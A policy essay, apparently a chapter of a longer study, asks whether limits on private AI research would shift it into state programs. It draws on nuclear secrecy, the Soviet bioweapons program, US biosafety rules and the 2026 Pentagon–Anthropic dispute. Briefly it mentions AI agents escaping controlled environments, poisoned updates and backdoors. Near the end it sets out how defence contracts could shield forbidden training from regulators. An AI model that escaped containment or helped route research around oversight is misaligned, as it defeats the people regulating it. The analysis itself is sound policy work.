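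The Commission used its secrecy powers to restrict private research in two cases while government research continued. One involved gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium more cheaply than the huge plants of the time and are easier to hide. Several companies were developing them in the 1960s. In 1967 the Commission ended the private work, fearing that the technology would spread, but kept its own program. That program was already several years old, so the limit didn't create it, but it did leave the government as the only developer in the United States.

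KMS Industries, a Michigan company, met the same rules when it began private work on laser fusion at the end of the 1960s. The physics was close to that of a hydrogen bomb, so the Commission treated the company's ideas as Restricted Data. It let KMS continue the research at its own expense, under a contract that imposed government secrecy and supervision. KMS produced fusion neutrons in 1974, but it became a government contractor because it ran short of money, and it survived mainly on federal contracts.

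The 1946 Act's clearest effect on a state program was abroad. It barred the Commission from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until there were effective international safeguards, and in practice it ended the wartime partnership with Britain. In January 1947 British ministers decided to build their own bomb. They might well have done so anyway, but several of them thought Britain could no longer rely on the Americans. Because one government had shut out another, the case is closer to the worry about how Beijing would see a Pentagon exempt from limits on AI research than to any worry about companies.

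### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher examine a limit on AI that would itself bring research under state control. Government agencies could classify dangerous AI research, including research done outside government, much as the Atomic Energy Act does with weapons data. They say they don't endorse giving this scheme priority over other policies, but they think it could keep methods away from terrorists and rival governments. They also think born secrecy, under which nuclear weapons data is classified from its creation, may have helped prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. They compare computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science.

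No agency has the power to do this now. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make a decision of great economic or political importance, so Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law. That law would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. Blocking research before it is published is a "prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That standard comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

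The government has convinced a court once that publishing nuclear secrets would do irreparable damage to the nation. In 1979 *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish an article that claimed to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked it. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed much the same information, so no higher court decided whether born secrecy is constitutional. Mark and Scher doubt that the case would help much with AI. The government had evidence of what hydrogen bombs do, but as of September 2025 Mark and Scher thought there had been no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. The government could now point to cases, cited by House members, of AI agents escaping from controlled environments, but an escape still falls short of irreparable damage to the nation.

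Academic research would have the most protection, and company research perhaps somewhat less. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat training algorithms as speech because engineers write and discuss them, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. The argument about algorithms relies on a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein won the right to publish an encryption program, but that ruling does not bind other courts.

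These obstacles apply when a government wants to silence outsiders, but it can bind its own employees and contractors to secrecy far more easily. In Snepp v. United States (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book because he had published it without the agency clearance he had agreed to obtain. The easiest lawful way to keep AI research secret is therefore to fund it, through contracts or a "Manhattan Project" for AI. A security agency that lost in court against a university could offer the researchers a contract instead.

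Even a scheme that survived in court would tie researchers to the state. If Congress copied the 1946 rules, researchers would need an FBI investigation before they could see one another's work. Many people in AI laboratories are not American citizens and would struggle to get clearances. University groups would have to stop or move into cleared facilities, and small companies might have to do the same. The frontier developers would cope best, because they already keep many of their methods secret and have the money for secure sites. They would still own their laboratories but would need official permission to discuss their results, a form of soft nationalization. Outsiders would also learn less about the research, as they would under a classified contract.

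Classification also does not stop the research itself. A company could carry out autonomous successor training if everyone who knew about it had a clearance. The main obstacle to private bombs was the need for plutonium or enriched uranium. Secrecy was a weaker obstacle, since the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and the *Progressive* article drew on public sources. Mark and Scher acknowledge that the physical barriers are much lower for AI, which makes secrecy harder to enforce. If chips are the nearest equivalent to fissile material, a law controlling large clusters of them would limit dangerous training more than a law controlling papers.

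Mark and Scher consider licensing for the development and release of AI models, as opposed to research papers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is one of the examples they draw on. They expect licensing to fare better in court, as long as the rules include clear standards, quick decisions and a right to judicial review. But the nuclear licensing system has never covered the weapons plants. An AI law that copied its definition of "person" would exempt whichever agency ran the government's AI program, and copying section 110 as well would exempt the agency's contractors.

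## Biological research: the Soviet weapons program and the rules on American laboratories

Congress openly exempted the nuclear weapons complex from licensing. The Soviet biological weapons program, the best-known case of a state doing forbidden research, had no such exemption and grew in secret, even though the Soviet government had signed a treaty banning it. American rules on biological research have mostly bound government-funded laboratories more tightly than private companies, the opposite of what critics of AI limits expect.

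### A ban without inspectors

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Earlier talks had always covered biological and chemical weapons together. President Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons program on November 25 of that year, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), a paper submitted to Congress, the American and Soviet negotiators dropped on-site inspection and a ban on research from the British draft.

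The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and took effect in March 1975. The convention bars member states from developing, producing or keeping biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, and from making weapons or equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. Whether a state may legally keep anthrax therefore depends on how much it has and what it is for.

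A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention also required each member to ban the same activities by anyone on its territory, so it was meant to bind companies as well as armies. The U.S. Congress did not make private violations a specific crime until 1990.

### What the Soviet Union built

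The Soviet biological weapons program began in about 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the program. In 1974 the government created Biopreparat, an agency that claimed to develop medicines and vaccines but took orders on weapons from the military's General Staff. Estimates of its staff range from 30,000 to 40,000. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programs, reports about 15,000 more workers at the Defense Ministry's own sites.

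Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the Soviet program, across Biopreparat and the ministries of defense, agriculture and health. At least seven or eight were reserve factories, which together could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents for use as weapons, along with systems to deliver them, but none of the stockpiled strains had been genetically modified.

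The program was also cheap for its size. *Nuclear blindness* puts the cost of Biopreparat's first 15 years at 1.5 billion rubles or more, a modest sum compared with the cost of nuclear weapons research. Much of its equipment would have looked normal in a drug factory, so satellite photographs revealed little. A frontier AI program would be harder to hide, at least while training needs large data centers with their own power supplies. But an inspector who found the building would still not know what the computers were doing.

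On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident and raised it with Moscow in 1980, but they had no right to inspect the site. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had found the meat story plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and identified 66 deaths (other counts range from 64 to 68). Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died farther along the same line, which contaminated meat could not explain.

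The West learned the scale of the program only when insiders defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. In March 1990 the United States and Britain jointly asked Moscow to close the program. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen more occasions by July 1991 when Western leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leadership about it. Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying that the program existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it.

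Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's second-ranking scientist, defected the same year and confirmed its size. In September 1992 Russia promised to give American and British visitors access to its military biological facilities, but talks on carrying this out ended in 1996 without result. In 2014, Leitenberg reported that three Defense Ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Russia now claims all the Soviet work was defensive. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, Western officials and analysts still have doubts about its compliance.

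### Why Moscow broke the treaty

The documents from 1969 to 1971, when Soviet leaders decided on the weapons program, are still secret, so historians have to infer the leaders' motive secondhand. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, relies largely on interviews with Biopreparat scientists, whose clearances were too low to give them access to the decision.

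Zilinskas gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics. Ovchinnikov saw that genetic engineering was about to transform biology in the West and wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists nearly all agreed that Ovchinnikov was the program's most important advocate.

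He had an ally in General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the older weapons program since 1954. That program was stagnating, and some officers thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Genetic engineering gave Smirnov a reason to expand it. He could promise germs that resisted antibiotics, for use against Americans who survived a nuclear war or against China's much larger population. Scientific ambition, Smirnov's interest in his own department, and fear of the United States and China together seem to me a sufficient explanation, even without the treaty.

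Distrust of the Americans also played a part. When a Soviet delegation toured the former US weapons laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told Biopreparat scientists that the United States was still making biological weapons, and some Soviet officials believed the work had moved to universities and companies. Alibekov later wrote that he had believed this until he toured the American sites in December 1991.

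American agencies had encouraged the suspicion. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed on messages claiming that a secret American program continued, and the deception ended only in mid-1971. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, concludes that the deception may have reinforced an existing belief. Leitenberg, drawing on his interviews with former officials, thinks it did not affect the decision. He adds that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, but papers written at least 15 years later are weak evidence of what the leadership believed in 1971.

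The ban probably made cheating more attractive. Once the Americans had given up their weapons, a Soviet arsenal would face no rival and few defenses. Zilinskas also lists the good prospects for secrecy among the reasons for going ahead. But Nixon's decision also helped the officers who thought biological weapons were useless. An AI treaty that bound governments without inspection would create the same temptation to cheat and put the country that complied at risk.

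The Soviet program does not show the kind of displacement that limits on AI companies might cause. The Soviet Union had no private biotechnology firms to restrict, the weapons program was more than 40 years old when the treaty opened for signature, and the leadership approved the expansion before signing. The whole program therefore belongs to $S_0$ in the displacement test.

Under Lysenko, Soviet restrictions on civilian science pushed researchers toward a weapons establishment. While genetics was forbidden, a few directors of physics and chemistry institutes hired geneticists under false pretenses. The Institute of Molecular Genetics grew out of the Kurchatov Institute, which had designed the first Soviet atomic bomb. Banned research thus survived in a laboratory that the state needed too much to purge. However, the directors were protecting colleagues against government policy, and the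 geneticists were doing basic science, so the case is weak evidence that a government would take over research it had forbidden to others.

### American rules that bound public laboratories first

American scientists themselves asked for the first limits on genetic engineering. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines that banned a few kinds of experiment, such as cloning genes from the most dangerous pathogens, and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment.

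The guidelines were conditions on federal money, and other federal agencies agreed to follow them. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but a company that paid for its own research could ignore them. In 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers each proposed to extend controls to private laboratories. Many scientists lobbied against the bills, fears about the research faded, and by the end of 1978 the bills had failed. Most companies said they would comply voluntarily, and some cities, starting with Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed binding rules.

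The American rules affected where scientists tried to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard needed the highest level of containment to work with the human gene and could not find a suitable laboratory in the United States. In 1978 the group took the experiment to Porton Down, the British government's biological defense center, where contamination ruined it. Genentech, a new company in California, succeeded first, also in 1978. It avoided the strictest controls by building the gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells.

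So a limit on civilian research sent scientists to a military laboratory for a few weeks, but only to use its containment rooms. The British government did not take over the project. The rules gave a more important advantage to Genentech, a private company they did not bind, although Genentech also had a good technical idea and might have won anyway.

### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

After 1969 American military research on biological weapons was supposed to be purely defensive. The Acronym Institute quotes a 1989 Pentagon statement that the program "does not include the development of any weapons, even defensive ones." The Pentagon also said that all the work was unclassified, though some results might be classified. It listed the laboratories and contractors involved.

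On September 4, 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad of The New York Times revealed three secret projects that had begun under President Clinton:

- In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency had copies of a Soviet germ bomblet built and tested with harmless material.
- In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency bought ordinary commercial equipment and assembled a small germ factory in Nevada, to find out whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. It produced harmless relatives of anthrax.
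- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a genetically modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the vaccine given to American soldiers worked against it.

Officials defended the projects as protective and therefore legal. According to MDWiki's *Project Jefferson*, Pentagon lawyers had reviewed that project and found it consistent with the treaty. Clear Vision was harder to defend because the treaty allows small amounts of a germ for protective purposes but makes no such exception for delivery devices. Defenders had to argue that a model built for testing was not "designed" for hostile use, and pointed out that it lacked a fuse.

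*United States biodefense international law and the problem of intent* places "threat assessment" projects such as these in a wide gray area between banned and permitted work. Making a weapon to study it takes much the same laboratory work as making one to use, so an outsider has to judge by intent. Secrecy made intent harder to judge. Members of the convention have exchanged annual reports on their biodefense work since the late 1980s, but the United States had left Clear Vision out of its reports, according to Wikipedia's *Project Clear Vision*. Six weeks before the Times article, the Bush administration had also rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the convention.

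These projects were tiny compared with Biopreparat, and there is no evidence that the United States meant to build an arsenal. They matter for AI because a security agency could justify autonomous successor training in the same way, by saying it had to build a dangerous system to learn what an enemy's might do. A limit with an exception for defensive research would allow such training unless somebody outside the agency could examine the project.

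### Select agent rules in federal laboratories

The US rules on "select agents", the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, apply to government laboratories too. A 1996 law first regulated their shipment. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in autumn 2001, Congress required every laboratory that held a select agent to register. The FBI later concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's main biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had sent the letters. But he died before any trial, and a scientific review found the genetic evidence inconclusive on its own.

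The Sanders–Casar bill leaves open whether it covers government agencies, but the regulations define an "entity" to include "any government agency (Federal, State, or local)" as well as companies and universities. An Army laboratory must register, accept inspections and report losses and accidental releases, and its staff need FBI clearance before handling the agents. The statute has exemptions for such things as diagnostic laboratories, licensed products and public health emergencies, but no general exemption for national security.

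Civilian regulators have used these powers against the military. In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suspended select agent work at the Fort Detrick laboratory, partly because of problems with decontaminating its wastewater. The laboratory did not regain full permission until spring 2020. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has never been able to suspend work at a plutonium plant, because it can only make recommendations.

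The system has weaknesses. In 2015 the Pentagon admitted that an Army site in Utah had mailed out live anthrax for more than a decade, believing it was dead. The CDC and the Agriculture Department, which enforce the rules, also run laboratories that hold select agents, and government auditors criticized this lack of independence in 2017. The rules also depend on counting physical stocks, and they control possession more than the experiments a laboratory performs. A model's weights would be harder to control this way, because anyone with access can copy them in a few hours.

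### Risky pathogen research in 2025 and 2026

Federal controls on experiments have mostly been conditions of federal funding, as the NIH guidelines were. The government stopped funding some studies of influenza and coronaviruses in 2014 and resumed in 2017 with extra review. A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more harmful. The order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than fourteen months.

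The US government published the resulting policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on July 20, 2026. It bars federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research is likely to produce one of seven outcomes, such as easier transmission or resistance to treatment, and could seriously harm society. If such an outcome is possible but not likely, an independent panel must first review the project and recommend whether to fund it. The ban mostly excludes purely computational work.

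The policy explicitly covers government laboratories. It applies to agencies that conduct research as well as those that fund it, and its definition of a principal investigator includes scientists at federal laboratories and at government sites run by contractors. Those contractor-run sites would include Los Alamos and Livermore, whose operators are not covered by the nuclear licensing system.

Security research is still subject to review, but an agency may ask the panel to decide within 30 days instead of the usual 90 if the expected benefits exceed the risks and the research is "critical to national security". The policy also permits developing medical defenses against biological weapons, so a military laboratory might argue that it needed a Jefferson-style experiment to test a vaccine. The panel would have to weigh that argument, but the same government appoints its members, and its annual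 public report will omit anything that could compromise national security.

Private companies have more freedom. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must report its privately funded risky research each year, but one that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping private work would require a new statute. The 2025 order asked for a strategy within 180 days on research without federal funding, but in July 2026 the government was still promising that a working group would explore the options.

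The new policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, and experts fear it will weaken preparation for future outbreaks (Infection Control Today, 2026). In September, projects that NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous were still on hold, awaiting NIH's detailed rules (NIH, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*).

A president can therefore restrict federal laboratories by order but needs an act of Congress to restrict companies. The same would be true of automated AI research, so a president who wanted the Pentagon and its contractors to follow the same limits as private developers could start by ordering the Pentagon to follow them. But a later president could withdraw the order just as easily, and an agency that received a secret waiver would have no reason to disclose it.

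## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and defence contracts as a way around limits

Washington has limited risky biological research mostly by attaching conditions to its grants. In early 2026 the Pentagon used its money for the opposite purpose, trying to make Anthropic give up limits the company had set for itself. Anthropic refused, and the resulting lawsuits produced a detailed public record of how defense officials treat a supplier that turns them down.

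### The agreements of 2025

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, of which it committed about $2 million at the start. OpenAI was to build prototypes of "frontier AI capabilities" for combat and administration. A month later the office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic was to integrate and optimize AI across the department over two years, according to Judge Rita Lin's detailed account of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

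The security agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users. Anthropic gained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It was also the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Claude Gov came with looser rules than the commercial product. Anthropic let the Pentagon use it to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores a monitoring tool gave them, and it could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. If officials had used Claude Gov to help train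 another model, Anthropic would have known only if somebody told it.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its department-wide platform for AI tools. It told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring the clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services and directing the military to become "AI-first".

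From December to early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

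Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged equipment out of sensitive systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a threat to it.

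Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and forbade military contractors to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which both work for the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing power.

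Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum afterward, on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, news reports cited by Lin said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the ban. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that technical controls would back up these limits. Amodei called these controls "safety theater" in a staff memo that soon leaked. xAI had reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard for classified work a few days before the ban. Press reports in late April said Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. In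 May, the Pentagon announced a larger group of suppliers for its classified networks that did not include Anthropic.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
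| The catch-all wording | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin also ruled against the announcements of February 27. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She found no statute that let Hegseth order contractors to boycott a company. The government had dropped its original claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and now argued that Anthropic might poison a future update. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. Her judgment made an earlier temporary injunction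 permanent and canceled the designation under the defense procurement law, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

In April, the appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision, according to the order printed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They were unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during "an active military conflict" (the United States was then fighting Iran), according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

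At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that a model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both voted for the Pentagon in September. Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is a way of manipulating a product. He had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but the statute depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

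The two courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same history. The Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's calls for AI safety rules, so Katsas inferred that it did not mind the advocacy and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin inferred that the Pentagon did not mind the contract restrictions either, since it had worked under them for two years, and that it acted when the argument became public. Officials could well have had both motives. Which one dominated matters little to the displacement claim, because neither judge attributed the ban to a law limiting AI companies.

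Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it, and warned that the government could now label any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction that officials disliked. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. Anthropic argued in its October 13 petition for a rehearing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

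Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among the former security officials who supported the petition (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on November 18, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018. The government had also appealed Lin's temporary injunction to the appeals court for the western states, which paused that appeal after both sides asked to wait for the Washington ruling.

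For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

Katsas's reasoning could affect limits on automated AI research. If a state required developers to train their models to refuse to build a successor without human approval, a developer that complied would be building a restriction into its product. If a supplier's reasons for its conduct don't matter, the Pentagon could exclude that developer for obeying the law. The Pentagon would still have to find a security risk and show that milder measures were not reasonably available, but the court readily accepted both findings in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon could then reward companies for keeping a second, unrestricted model for government use, without forbidding anything.

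### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could direct industry toward military needs. It has since renewed most of the act's powers many times, and two of them are relevant here.

The first lets the president issue priority orders, which a company must accept and fill ahead of its other customers' orders if he finds it capable of doing so. The Pentagon routinely uses this power to get parts and materials ahead of other buyers. The second, allocation, lets the president direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. He could in principle use it to assign computing power to a defense project. Allocation is much rarer, and the act makes it harder to use for controlling an ordinary civilian market.

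The 1950 act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Under what remains of the act, officials can tell a company what to supply first but cannot take it over, so an order to Anthropic would have been soft nationalization at most.

The government's power to compel Anthropic would have depended on what it ordered. It could most easily have demanded the existing model on new terms, since the Pentagon already had Claude and the usage restrictions existed only in the contract. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regularly established terms of sale. The act itself bars suppliers from giving priority orders worse terms than comparable orders. Anthropic could have argued that it banned the same two uses for everyone and that the Pentagon's terms were already the loosest it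 offered.

An order to retrain Claude to remove its trained-in reluctance would have been harder to defend. The government's best argument is that the act's definition of "services" includes effort needed to develop a critical technology. It could also cite March 2020, when Trump invoked the act to make General Motors, a carmaker, supply ventilators. That precedent is weak because the company had already begun preparing to make them. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Anthropic could also have raised the First Amendment, arguing that writing a training program is a form of speech.

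Compulsion would also have been awkward in practice. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would not worry a frontier developer, though its executives might fear prison. The government could not easily stop researchers from resigning, or tell a half-hearted effort from a sincere one. In his own memorandum, Michael warned of hidden biases and backdoors in a model from a "hostile party". A model Anthropic trained under orders would have deserved that suspicion much more than one it sold willingly.

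Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on any of this.

The act could also weaken a civilian limit because it protects a person from "damages or penalties" for acts that result from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A company that trained a forbidden model under a priority order would cite this protection. Congress could prevent this by stating in the limit that the protection does not apply, but a state legislature could not, because federal law would prevail.

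### How a contract could move limited research

An agency would not need to compel a willing company to do the research. If a law forbade autonomous successor training by companies but its drafters overlooked contractors, the agency could arrange the research through a defence contract.

A defence contract meant to get around limits on private developers could start as an "other transaction", a flexible agreement exempt from most federal procurement rules. OpenAI's 2025 award took this form. The Pentagon would describe the research as a military prototype. A phrase like "frontier AI capabilities" is broad enough to cover anything from a testing tool to a new model.

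The company would then put the work behind a security boundary. It would need a cleared facility and cleared staff, which would exclude many of its foreign researchers. Computing power would be the bigger obstacle, because the classified clouds are much smaller than the clusters companies use to train their best models. The agency could pay for a secure cluster, or let the company train on ordinary machines and keep only the purpose and the results secret. The agency would not always need to classify anything, because a standard Pentagon contract clause forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about their work without permission.

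A contractor normally keeps title to the software it writes, and the government gets broad rights to use what it paid for. An agency could instead negotiate to own the model's weights. The company could then claim that it had not supplied a model of its own to the market. That claim would help it under the EU's AI Act, but less under a law such as SB 53, which covers whoever trains the model.

Any lasting benefit to the company would depend on whether it could reuse what its engineers learned under the contract. If they discovered a better training method and the agency classified it, the company could not lawfully use it in a commercial product. If the agency left it unclassified, the company could do otherwise forbidden research for the government and then use the results in its own models. A law to prevent this would have to cover the use of the resulting methods as well as the training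 runs.

The last step is to keep regulators out. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and a company bound to secrecy could truthfully tell other state regulators that it was not free to answer. Even federal inspectors with clearances would need the agency to agree that they had a need to know. Under a 1958 law, the government can also promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work, which would remove one of the company's financial reasons to be careful.

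Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon already had several of these features, including the cleared facility, the classified networks and a supplier that could not observe what its customer did. But the Pentagon was mostly using models that Anthropic had trained for its own reasons. The contract's ceiling of $200 million over two years was also small for a company whose valuation reportedly passed $900 billion in 2026. A frontier developer would accept such a contract mainly for the legal permission or the government's goodwill.

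### Government programs that automate research

Government agencies do pay for AI that carries out research. The largest publicly announced effort is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order required the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data to AI models and robotic laboratories. It also required the department to train models for particular sciences and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The priority fields include biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum computing and semiconductors. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

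AI research isn't one of Genesis's priority fields, but Genesis gives the Energy Department some of the tools to automate it. Better semiconductors would speed up AI research indirectly, and a platform on which agents run chemistry experiments could also run machine learning experiments. The department's nuclear weapons agency reacted quickly to Trump's ban in February, issuing stop-work orders to Anthropic and telling its teams to pause work that used Claude. An agency that depends on a private model can suddenly lose it for political reasons, and officials might use that as an argument for building their own.

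DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, came closer to automating AI research in 2016, when it started Data-Driven Discovery of Models. The program paid teams to develop software that could choose and tune machine-learning models for people without data-science training. It automated a small part of AI research, at a scale far below that of a frontier model. A newer DARPA program, Exponentiating Mathematics, aims to develop an AI "co-author" for mathematicians. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, ran a program called TrojAI to detect hidden triggers in AI models, but it did not automate AI research.

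None of these programs pays a frontier developer to have its models design their successors. They show that the state's interest in automating research predates any limit on AI companies, so this work belongs to $S_0$, the amount the state would do anyway. Agencies may be doing more in secret, since a classified contract for successor training might appear in the public budget only as part of a larger sum, if at all.

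### Who should set the terms

The Pentagon's main argument was about democratic authority, since Americans elect the president who commands the armed forces and the Congress that makes the laws binding them, but did not elect Amodei. Michael complained that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their bans. If that is accurate, his objection to an "approval role" had some basis, because commanders would not want to call a supplier during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

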